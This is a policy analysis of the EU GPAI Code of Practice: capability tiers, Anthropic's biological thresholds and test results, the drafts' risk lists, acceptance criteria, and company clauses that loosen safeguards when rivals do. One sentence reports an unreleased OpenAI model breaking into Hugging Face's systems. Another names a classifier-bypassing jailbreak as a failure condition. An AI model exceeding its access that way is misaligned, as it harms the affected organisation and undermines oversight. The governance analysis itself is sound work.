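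Measure 7.6 requires a company to update the report when something materially undermines the justification, such as a serious incident, new tools for the model or evidence that a test was misleading. If the company makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless their abilities have not changed or it will release a more capable model within a month.

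A further exemption covers "similarly safe or safer" models. To qualify, a model must not raise risk scenarios materially different from those of a reference model that the company can treat as safe. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. Small gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk do not disqualify it.

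Anthropic made a comparable judgement about Claude Opus 5, a model it released in 2026, concluding that its chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of an earlier model, Mythos 5. On one set of virology questions, Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 in the older version (0.59 against 0.56) but lower in an updated version (0.55 against 0.59). Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, and it may well be right. On a strict reading of the Code's test, however, the choice of version could decide whether a model qualifies.

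The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Similarly safe models need no summary. The DSA, by contrast, requires large platforms to publish their risk assessments and audit reports.

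Many system cards already contain more than such a summary would. A company that stopped publishing them might still comply with the Code if it could argue that the public did not need the information. California went further on frameworks, with a state law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework under that law in December 2025 and now uses the same document to comply with the EU's Code.

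### One biological threshold, from policy to report

CB-1 is Anthropic's current name for its threshold for helping novices with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, gives one definition of CB-1 for both the company's voluntary policy and its compliance framework. Anthropic therefore carried a threshold from its own policy into a document it uses to show compliance with EU law. This shows how easily a company threshold fits the Code's tiers, but not where the drafters found the idea, because they had already finished.

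The card covers two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. Three kinds of automated test are relevant to CB-1.

| Test | Result | Level Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the acquisition of a pathogen, task 1 | 0.81 | Above 0.80 |
| Planning the acquisition of a pathogen, task 2 | 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
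| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that evades screening by suppliers | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All criteria for all 10 pathogens |

Three of the four results are above the notable level. Anthropic still finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model has passed the threshold, and as a precaution it treats this one as if it has. It also doubts that the DNA test is a good indication of whether a design would work in a laboratory, and intends to drop it.

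This caution is in tension with the Code's requirement for measurable tiers. The tests produce scores, but none directly measures whether a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. A company could formally satisfy Measure 4.1 by naming test scores in its Framework. But if it later stopped trusting a test, it would have to either keep following it or revise the Framework and explain why.

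Because Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached, its Framework needs a higher tier that Mythos 5.1 has not reached. CB-2, the company's threshold for new weapons, can serve as that tier. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of it. Biology experts who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert gave it a 4, the score for insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. The model made confident plans that ignored practical obstacles, and users without the expertise to challenge it tended to carry its errors forward.

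A defensive exercise gave a less reassuring result. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the teams included plant-disease specialists. Those teams did slightly better overall, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the others', and the best team without plant-disease specialists beat one of them on every measure. If a model can largely make up for missing expertise in defence, it may also do so in attack, although protecting a crop is a different problem from building a weapon.

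In its outside review of the CB-2 decision, MCNAIR noted that the decision depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Outside reviewers can examine the published scores and ratings, but they cannot repeat an expert panel's sessions with a version of the model without safeguards.

The Framework would also have to estimate when Anthropic expects to reach CB-2. That is harder than judging that the current model falls short, because the company would have to predict how quickly weaknesses such as poor judgement and a lack of original ideas will disappear. It would also need to justify why CB-1 and CB-2 cover only chemical and biological weapons, since the Code's specified risk includes radiological and nuclear weapons as well. METR's template leaves both out of the tier on the grounds that radiological weapons would probably kill relatively few people and that an AI model cannot overcome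 the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material.

For safeguards at CB-1, Anthropic lists its existing ASL-3 protections, including payments to people who report weaknesses. It also restricts some biology research that could be misused, a precaution it first took with Mythos 5. The list is probably detailed enough for a Framework because Measure 1.1 requires so little.

The Model Report would then have to defend the decision to release. According to the card, the safeguards make the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible", for reasons Anthropic gives in its latest risk report. The Model Report would have to explain why that remaining risk is acceptable and how much margin for error the company has left. It would also have to name conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. Obvious candidates are a jailbreak that reliably gets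 past the classifiers and theft of the weights.

The AI Office would also see the underlying material. The card describes five automated evaluations for chemical and biological risk, two of them for CB-2, so the minimum would be 25 random samples, five from each evaluation. Confidential reporting makes most sense here, because publishing raw answers to questions about acquiring pathogens could help an attacker.

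A Model Report must describe each version on offer and how its safeguards and risks differ, including the differences between Fable and Mythos. GovAI found that evaluations had concentrated on standard public releases and covered trusted-access programmes like the one for Mythos less consistently. It also found that companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and formats differ so much. Since the Code lets each company choose its methods, the AI Office could receive complete reports from several providers and still be unable to tell which model was the most dangerous.

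Changes made after release could trigger the duty to update. Anthropic launched an earlier model, Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked, and later worked on refining those safeguards. Even a useful change, such as unblocking harmless research, would require the company to reassess the model first if it materially weakened the case for release. The six-monthly update may matter less. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on 9 November, ten weeks after the 5.1 card. At that pace, the AI Office will often receive a report on a newer model before the update on the old one is due.

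### Risk-management standards and banking rules as rival sources

The order of the Code's steps matches that of ISO 31000, an international guideline on risk management for organisations of any kind: identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment. Company policies do not account for this order.

The Code's wording also suggests that it draws on ISO 31000. That guideline defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". The Code's glossary defines systemic risk management as "coordinated processes and measures to direct an organisation with regard to systemic risk". Both also define the source of a risk as something that can give rise to it "alone or in combination". These similarities support the drafters' statement that they were aligning the Code with existing standards.

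General standards do not explain the tiers, however. Under ISO 31000, an organisation should set criteria for judging its risks, but the standard does not specify which criteria to use. Risk managers usually combine the likelihood of harm with its severity, and Measure 3.4 requires companies to estimate both. But the Code requires companies to use capabilities when deciding what risk is acceptable, and makes the use of risk estimates optional. This follows the companies' approach. A drafter working only from general standards would probably have required risk estimates and made capabilities optional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded company frameworks on risk-management criteria, which would make little sense if the frameworks already followed general risk-management practice closely.

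Commitment 8, on responsibility inside the company, owes much less to AI developers. Measure 8.1 divides the work into four roles:

- oversight, typically by a committee of the board;
- ownership, by the executives who run research and products;
- support and monitoring, by an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products;
- assurance, by internal auditors or a similar body, with outside help where appropriate.

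A company that assigns the roles in this way, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. Company policies had named people in charge, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, but had not divided the work like this. The scheme closely matches the "three lines" model that banks and other large firms use, in which managers are responsible for risks, specialists monitor them and internal auditors check the work of both, all under the board's oversight. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, had proposed the model for AI developers in a 2023 paper. The drafters could easily have learned of it through Markus Anderljung, who also came from GovAI.

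Some of the language comes from financial regulation. The Code's glossary defines a management body partly by its power to set "the organisation's strategy, objectives, and overall direction". The EU's 2013 directive on banks uses the same phrase with "institution's" in place of "organisation's". Measure 8.3 requires a healthy "risk culture" and lists indicators of one, starting with the tone set by leaders, open communication and challenge, and incentives. In 2014 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, told bank supervisors to look for the same three things, along with accountability.

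The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how the commitment's three measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. It adds a checklist for Measure 8.1, where the Commission sees the greatest need for clarification. The report dates from October 2026, after the Code was drafted, so it is evidence of how the Commission reads the text rather than of how the drafters wrote it.

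The AI Act left out the DSA's independent compliance department, but Measure 8.1 of the Code partly restores the idea by separating the executive who monitors risk from those who build and sell models. The Code and the DSA may be alike here because both borrowed from banking regulation. The DSA's rule that a company cannot remove its head of compliance without the management body's approval closely follows the 2013 banking directive's rule for heads of risk management.

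## Which risks count as systemic, and why did the drafters change the list?

The Code sets out how a company should manage systemic risks, but its effect depends on which risks count as systemic. The drafters had two very different lists to draw on, one from the DSA and one from the company frameworks.

### Two lists with little in common

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to assess four categories of systemic risk:

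- the spread of illegal content through the service;
- harm to fundamental rights, in particular dignity, privacy, data protection, free expression, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

A platform has to cover all four, even if it expects to find little under one of them.

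Company frameworks cover fewer kinds of harm, nearly all of them catastrophic. When the drafters started work in autumn 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between them had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously or automate AI research. OpenAI also had one for persuasion. None of the three had a threshold for discrimination, privacy or illegal content.

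Persuasion is the main overlap with the DSA, because an unusually persuasive model could affect an election. The other risks correspond less closely. A biological attack would harm public health, for example, but a platform assessing public health risks is more likely to look at false medical claims spreading among its users.

The difference partly reflects method. A capability threshold needs a point at which a model becomes dangerous. We can imagine such a point for help with a biological weapon, but there is none for discrimination. A weak model that screens job applications for thousands of employers may do more harm than a highly capable one that nobody uses for hiring. The DSA's focus on a service's effects on society suits this kind of risk better.

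### From six compulsory risks to four

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
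| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional list | Part of a compulsory search |
| Privacy | Companies may add it | Companies must consider it | Optional list | Part of a compulsory search |

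In the European Commission's first draft, the drafters named six risks that every signatory would treat as systemic. They had not yet settled the criteria for choosing these risks, and in the same section they asked participants what the criteria should be. They also asked how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and with intimate images made without consent.

The European Commission's second draft contains the considerations that the drafters said they had used. They cut the list of systemic risks to five by moving automated AI research into a broader risk. They kept discrimination, giving as examples automated decisions about large numbers of people and models that pass illegal biases on to many downstream products. In a note, the AI Office suggested that parts of the list might belong in its guidelines instead, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every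 provider, including those that do not sign the Code.

In March, the drafters moved discrimination to a list of other risks "for potential consideration". Critics called the risks on this list voluntary, and they nearly were. The European Commission's third draft did little to make a company look for them, and in a note on their changes the drafters themselves wrote of risks that "providers may choose to assess and mitigate". But under the draft, signatories "shall additionally select" any other systemic risk that is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, so a company that found such a risk would have had to assess it.

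### Tests that favoured what developers could already measure

Some of the second draft's considerations came from the Act's definition of systemic risk, and others described the harm itself, such as how fast it arrives and whether anyone can reverse it. The rest were practical. Besides recognition in international documents, the drafters looked for two things:

- **Assessable at the level of model providers:** methods exist, or someone could reasonably develop them, and a provider can use them to assess the risk meaningfully.
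- **Established practice:** existing work by providers, scientists or others has shown that it is possible to assess at least some aspects of the risk.

Developers had evaluated whether models could help with biological weapons for more than a year, and could do so on the model alone. A gradual loss of trust in the news media, which the first draft had mentioned under manipulation, depends on how millions of people use many different products over several years, and no leading developer had a threshold for it. The weapons risk easily meets both tests, while the loss of trust meets them only with difficulty, whichever would do more damage. Developers' earlier choices about what to measure could therefore influence the Code even if no drafter copied a company's list.

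But the tests also counted work by people outside the companies. Researchers had been measuring bias in language models for years, so discrimination passed. If the tests had been applied strictly, it might have passed more easily than loss of control. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face objected that science offered no agreed way to show due diligence on risks like loss of control. It thought this favoured well-resourced developers, which could at least produce results loosely related to the concern. It also called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. That judgement looks weaker now, because an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's own systems in 2026.

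The drafters removed the practical considerations from the third draft, saying they could change and might depend on the company. The two tests therefore help explain the December 2024 list, but they don't explain well why the drafters removed discrimination three months later.

The drafters said more about their reasons in an explainer that accompanied the third draft. *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from several groups including the 5Rights Foundation and ARTICLE 19, quotes the explainer and reports that the aim was to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" with a safety framework that "many companies are already using". The explainer cited nine such frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, Amazon and xAI. It acknowledges the corporate source more directly than the drafts do.

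The groups objected to that source because, they wrote, only one of the cited frameworks made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. They did not name it, but it was probably Cohere's, which covers discrimination and child sexual exploitation. A drafter who adopted both the other companies' method and their choice of risks would have had no tiers for most of the risks the DSA covers.

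### The dispute over fundamental rights

Complaints about fundamental rights began before the third draft. On 17 February 2025, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, briefed a parliamentary committee on the second draft. *AIG Newsletter 24 February 2025* summarises the briefing as saying that the draft lacked mandatory assessments for fundamental rights and the environment. This was too sweeping, because the draft still required the risk of discrimination to be assessed.

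The third draft made the dispute public. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’*, reported on 25 March that the lawmakers and the minister who had negotiated the Act had written to the Commission, arguing that ranking systemic risks in this way contradicted the law. According to Fortune (2025), they also worried that the Commission might be trying to please the Trump administration, which opposed the Act. Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak said that companies must assess these risks "without a complex maze of additional narrowing criteria" (DutchNews, *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations*, 2025).

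The negotiators' letter is good evidence of what they remember wanting but weaker evidence of what the Act means, because they wrote it a year after Parliament voted and a court would start from the adopted text.

The drafters gave two reasons for the shorter list. They had focused it on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, the abilities of the most advanced models. They also considered some omitted risks serious but "better addressed" by other rules, including the DSA, the GDPR and the AI Act's rules on finished systems. The civil society groups also answered a related argument that harm to rights appears more clearly in finished products, and that the companies building those products are therefore better placed to prevent it.

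Article 3(65) supports the first reason more than the critics acknowledged. The definition first requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and later lists fundamental rights among the things such a risk might harm. A threat to fundamental rights can therefore meet one part of the definition without meeting all of it. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a paper by the European branch of a digital-rights organisation, proposes considering the scale of a model's impact instead of tying risks strictly to new capabilities. This may be sensible policy, but it would leave the words "specific to" with little meaning.

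The critics have a better case on how strictly to read those words. If a risk were systemic only when it came solely from the most advanced models, even cyber offence might not qualify, since less advanced models can also help attackers. A more workable reading is that advanced capabilities must make the risk substantially worse. Discrimination can sometimes meet that test. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against it. This result does not show that discrimination generally grows with capability, but it makes excluding the whole category hard to justify.

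Article 51 also poses a problem for the strict reading, as the civil society groups argued. It lets the Commission classify a model as one with systemic risk because its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models. If only advanced capabilities could create systemic risk, the provider of a model classified for its impact might have no systemic risks to assess, which legislators are unlikely to have intended.

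The drafters' second reason has no basis in Article 3(65), which makes no exception for risks that another law covers or another company could handle. It does require that a risk be able to spread along the value chain, as a bias does when it passes from one model into hundreds of products. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared models to car engines, saying that authorities regulate engine safety directly instead of certifying every vehicle that contains one. EU law also requires approval of whole vehicles, so her comparison better supports duties at both levels.

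As policy, the drafters' division of labour is easier to defend. The maker of a recruitment tool knows what the tool is for and can test it on realistic applications, while the model's developer may not even know that the tool exists. But CDT found gaps in the laws that were supposed to take over:

- Many products built on these models fall outside the AI Act's high-risk categories.
- Providers of high-risk systems need to manage only risks that they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information, which may exclude a flaw in the model underneath.
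- The DSA's risk assessments cover a model's developer only if it also runs a very large platform or search engine.
- The Digital Markets Act does not require companies to assess risks to fundamental rights.

CDT also pointed out that the draft's transparency section did not require developers to tell downstream companies how they had checked their training data for bias. The drafters were therefore relying on those companies to deal with bias while giving them little of the information they would need.

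### The two tracks in the final Code

In July 2025, the drafters kept the four compulsory risks, now called specified systemic risks, and replaced the optional list with a search for risks that every signatory must carry out. Under Measure 2.1 in the text by Samwald and colleagues, a company first compiles a list of risks that its model could pose. Appendix 1.1 gives five types to draw on, taken directly from Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix also gives examples that companies must use in compiling the list, including discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power.

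The company then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides whether it is systemic. Under Appendix 1.2, a systemic risk must meet the elements of the Act's definition, including the link to high-impact capabilities. Other characteristics support that finding but are not required, such as a risk that grows with the model's reach or harm that is difficult to reverse. The sources of risk listed in Appendix 1.3 include discriminatory bias and the number of people who use the model.

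Suppose a company is considering whether its model could cause discrimination in hiring. It must put discrimination on its initial list, and it might find that the model is measurably biased and that many of its customers are employers. But if it concludes that the bias is no worse than in much weaker models, it can decide that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and stop assessing it. The Model Report must describe how the company identified its risks, so the AI Office could question that conclusion, but the Office would not receive a full analysis of the risk.

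If the company decides that the risk is systemic, it must develop scenarios, evaluate the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and set criteria for accepting the risk. If it uses other criteria because capability tiers do not suit the risk, it does not have to make a forecast.

A company has no such discretion over the four specified risks. It cannot conclude, for example, that loss of control is not systemic for its model, and the duties on tiers, planned safeguards and forecasts always apply. The companies' method is therefore strictest for these four risks, which, apart from manipulation, they had largely chosen themselves.

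The compulsory search is closer to the DSA, since it begins with broad harms to society and leaves the assessment to the company. But the DSA is stricter about rights, because a platform must assess them every year and cannot decide that they fall outside the definition. Discrimination is also still treated less strictly than in the second draft, which had made it compulsory for every signatory. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Benifei and another member of Parliament, Michael McNamara, welcomed the final text as a "compromise" but worried about how it would work in practice.

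### Harmful manipulation, where the two lists meet

Every draft listed manipulation as a compulsory risk, but the drafters defined it differently each time. In the first draft, it included disinformation, election interference and loss of trust in the media, all familiar subjects under the DSA. The second draft still focused on elections and public debate, but tied the risk to capabilities such as persuasion and autonomy.

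In the third draft, the drafters redefined the risk as a model distorting people's behaviour and causing them "to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", with significant harm on a large scale. The quoted words come from Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans certain manipulative AI systems, rather than from the DSA or a company framework. The drafters also referred to the Commission's guidelines on that ban. Under this definition, an election campaign that changed beliefs without causing a clearly harmful decision might not have counted.

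Under the final definition, a model creates the risk if it enables someone to strategically distort behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The drafters listed persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as the relevant capabilities, and warned that these could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. The definition combines harms close to those in Article 34 with the company frameworks' emphasis on what a model can do.

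OpenAI's 2023 framework had already graded persuasion by how effectively a model could change people's beliefs or lead them to act. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in every other category. Persuasion was therefore a good candidate under the "established practice" test when the drafters wrote their second draft.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, a month after the third draft. It said it would address persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The drafters made a similar argument about discrimination, that other rules could handle it better, but they did not accept that argument for manipulation, even though an industry paper had also proposed making manipulation optional. The final Code therefore required OpenAI, as a signatory, to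 set tiers for a risk it had just stopped tracking in its own framework.

Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The drafters cannot have drawn on it, because the Code came out two months earlier. But it shows that another leading developer considered manipulation suitable for a capability threshold five months after OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its own framework.

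Manipulation is difficult to fit into capability tiers because the danger depends on more than persuasive ability. A developer can test how often a conversation with its model changes someone's opinion and compare the result with that of human persuaders. But the effect on an election also depends on how many voters use the model, what other information they receive, and who controls the model. A moderately persuasive model in a popular chatbot could matter more than a far more persuasive one with few users. The Code requires companies to monitor a model after release. One suggested method is to watch social media for patterns of use, from which a company would learn more about the model's reach than from a persuasion test.

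## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Before July 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could rewrite their safety policies at will. Under the Code, a signatory uses the same kind of document as evidence that it complies with EU law. It may proceed with a model only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable, but it also writes the criteria for acceptable risk. A company whose model fails its own criteria could therefore make the model safer or loosen the criteria.

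### How a company sets its own limit

Companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Neither the AI Act nor the Code sets a maximum level, such as a yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people. The glossary by Samwald and colleagues defines acceptance criteria only as the criteria in its Framework that a company uses to decide whether risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the company must describe its criteria, explain how it will apply them, and justify how applying them "ensures" that each risk is acceptable. It must do the same for the model's overall risk, so showing that each risk falls just below a limit is not enough, though the Code gives no method for adding the risks up.

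CSET describes this step as providers comparing their risk estimates with predefined criteria. The comparison is less direct for the four specified risks, because their criteria must include tiers based on what a model can do. Suppose a company's model reaches the tier for helping novices make a known biological weapon, and its filters block nearly all dangerous requests. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how often the filters fail and how many people with harmful plans try to get past them, neither of which the tier covers. The company must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it may express the estimate in words such as "moderate", and it decides for itself whether a moderate risk is acceptable.

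The company then applies its criteria with a safety margin. Suppose it will not release a model that completes more than 50% of a set of laboratory-planning tasks, and a new model completes 40%. If better prompting might add six percentage points and further training another six, the company should treat the model as over the limit. The Code of Practice also lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties the margin should account for. A company that has underestimated its models before should therefore leave a wider margin, and the AI Office can check this against the company's record.

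Each company chooses both the risk limit and the size of the safety margin below it, which only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". A company with a lax limit may therefore permit more risk than one with a strict limit, even if its margin is wider. A fixed margin would have been hard to defend, though, because Anthropic had already abandoned its own sixfold margin.

The second draft of the Code, from December 2024, called for risk tiers on a fixed scale, comparable across signatories where possible, but the drafters dropped this from the final text. Two companies can now both report that a model is below their third tier and mean quite different things. With a common scale, the AI Office could have seen when one company had released a model at a level where another was still holding its model back. This would have shown which company was the most lenient, though it would not have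 set an acceptable level of risk.

The DSA has no fixed risk limit either, but an outside auditor reviews each platform's mitigation every year, and the Commission can disagree with both the platform and the auditor. Under the Code, outside evaluators may test a model, but the company decides how much weight to give their findings. Only the Commission can overrule the company's conclusion that a risk is acceptable.

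### Who sets the standard of good practice

The Code limits a company's discretion mainly through standards of quality. Its glossary defines best practice by what is "accepted amongst providers", and state of the art as going beyond that. The term "appropriate" covers anything suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether it is best practice, state of the art or something more innovative.

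These definitions could raise every provider's practices towards those of the leaders, because one developer's better method becomes the standard for all once the others recognise it. They could also let the industry define its own duty, since only providers' opinions count towards best practice. If no provider accepts outside audits as the best check on a company's decisions, audits do not count as best practice, even though they are routine in banking.

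The wording is open to some interpretation because it does not specify whether all, most or only a few providers must accept a method for it to qualify. It also refers to what providers accept as best rather than what they do, so a method could qualify even if most companies find it too expensive to use.

On methods of assessing risk, the Code's text favours the optimistic reading. A company's Framework, model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates must all be at least state of the art. Universities and government institutes can also advance the state of the art, so providers cannot hold it back by agreeing among themselves. A recital adds that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Signatories also agree to interpret the Code in line with the AI Office's guidance, which gives the Office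 some influence over what counts as state of the art. A company that relies on a particular practice to show that it follows the Code must be able to justify that choice when the Office asks.

The Code does much less to limit how much risk a company accepts. Measure 4.1 requires only "appropriate" risk tiers and an "appropriate" safety margin, and the definitions mainly concern methods. A company could use the best tests available, find a 1% chance of catastrophe and still call it acceptable. The AI Office could object that the criteria belong to a Framework that must itself be state of the art, or that nobody could justify such a risk, but the Code sets no numerical limit for it to cite.

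Following the Code's structure does not settle how much risk is acceptable. METR (2025) based its template for a Framework primarily on the Code's safety chapter, but warned that the template did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

### How much the leaders' practices could demand

If best practice does raise companies' standards, the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the leaders are. Six researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, provide a rough measure of this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025. They scored the twelve published company frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than statements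 of what a company "may" do. Two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. If a company adopted the best provision the researchers found in any framework for each criterion, it would score 54%.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with every peer's best provision |
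|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding what is acceptable | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

If "best practice" meant the best that any peer had promised, a typical company would have to triple its score, and even Anthropic would need another 20 percentage points. Meeting that standard would require provisions like G42's yearly external audits and OpenAI's board committee, which can review management's decisions. Competitors would find it hard to call these provisions unrealistic, because at least one company had already put each of them in writing.

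The Code probably requires less than this. The researchers note that their "leading practices" are not the Code's "best practices", and providers in general do not necessarily accept what one company has promised. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The Code's definition counts only providers of models with systemic risk, which may exclude some of those other companies. The 54% is therefore closer to an upper limit on what the published policies could establish as best practice. The state of the art could require more, because it also draws on work outside the companies.

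Copying the leading companies would help a signatory least in deciding how much risk is acceptable. Meta scored highest of the twelve companies on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, with only 22%. xAI gave a figure for some kinds of attack, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company stated what probability of such harm it would accept. None of the twelve explained how it had arrived at its tolerance, or showed that its safeguards at each threshold would keep the risk below it. Measure 4.1 requires a justification much like the second of these, so a signatory that adopted every provision its peers have published would still have to work out that justification, the hardest part, itself.

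*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores documents rather than conduct, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The researchers also scored whether a process existed, not how good it was, so a company could do well with a threshold set far too high to catch a dangerous model. The weights and many of the scores depend on judgement, although the researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so the low absolute scores mean less than the gaps between companies, which were all scored on the same criteria.

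### Safeguards that depend on a rival's conduct

Several company policies let the developer accept more risk if a competitor does. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a narrow exception of this kind. According to GovAI, it allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from 2024, broadened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then press the US government to regulate the risk.

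OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, announcing in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions for doing so: first confirming that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledging the adjustment publicly, checking that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeping its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

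Google DeepMind followed in September 2025. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, version 3.0 of its framework formally allowed the company to justify a release by how little risk it added compared with competitors' models. Version 2.0 had no such provision. Meta did not need a separate clause, because its threshold applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, and a model would not meet that threshold if a rival's model could enable the same scenario.

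The companies argue that a careful developer achieves little by stopping alone, because less careful competitors would release equally dangerous models and the careful developer would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

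An example with invented numbers shows the problem with this reasoning. Two companies sell models that could help terrorists. While both use strong filters, the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000. One company removes its filters, attackers switch to its model, and the chance rises to 10 in 1,000. If the other company then removes its filters too, the chance rises only to 11 in 1,000, so that company can truthfully claim that its decision added very little risk. But the public now faces eleven times the original risk, and neither company can reduce it much by restoring its filters alone.

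OpenAI's conditions would slow such a slide but might not stop it. A company that has to be only slightly more careful than the least careful developer can still end up with weak safeguards. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is stronger, but the second company in the example could argue that an increase from 10 to 11 is not meaningful.

### What the revisions of 2025 and 2026 loosened

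xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August did not. In July, between the two, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. The company also replaced "would" with "may" throughout and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

Google DeepMind made its definitions less precise in September 2025. Its threshold for automated AI research had given doubling the pace of 2020–2024 as an example of substantial acceleration, but the new version referred only to "historical rates". The company also replaced an earlier promise to update the safety case for a released model with a statement that it may do so if it considers this necessary.

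According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, neither company clearly justified these changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or wanted more freedom. A company can also shorten its public policy while tightening its internal procedures. The Code requires signatories to explain every update to their Frameworks, so the AI Office should at least receive a reason.

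OpenAI's April 2025 revision is harder to classify. Besides adding the clause on rivals, the company gave automated tests a larger role, explaining that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It kept expert-led "deep dives". More frequent testing could catch a dangerous ability sooner, but only if the automated tests can detect it.

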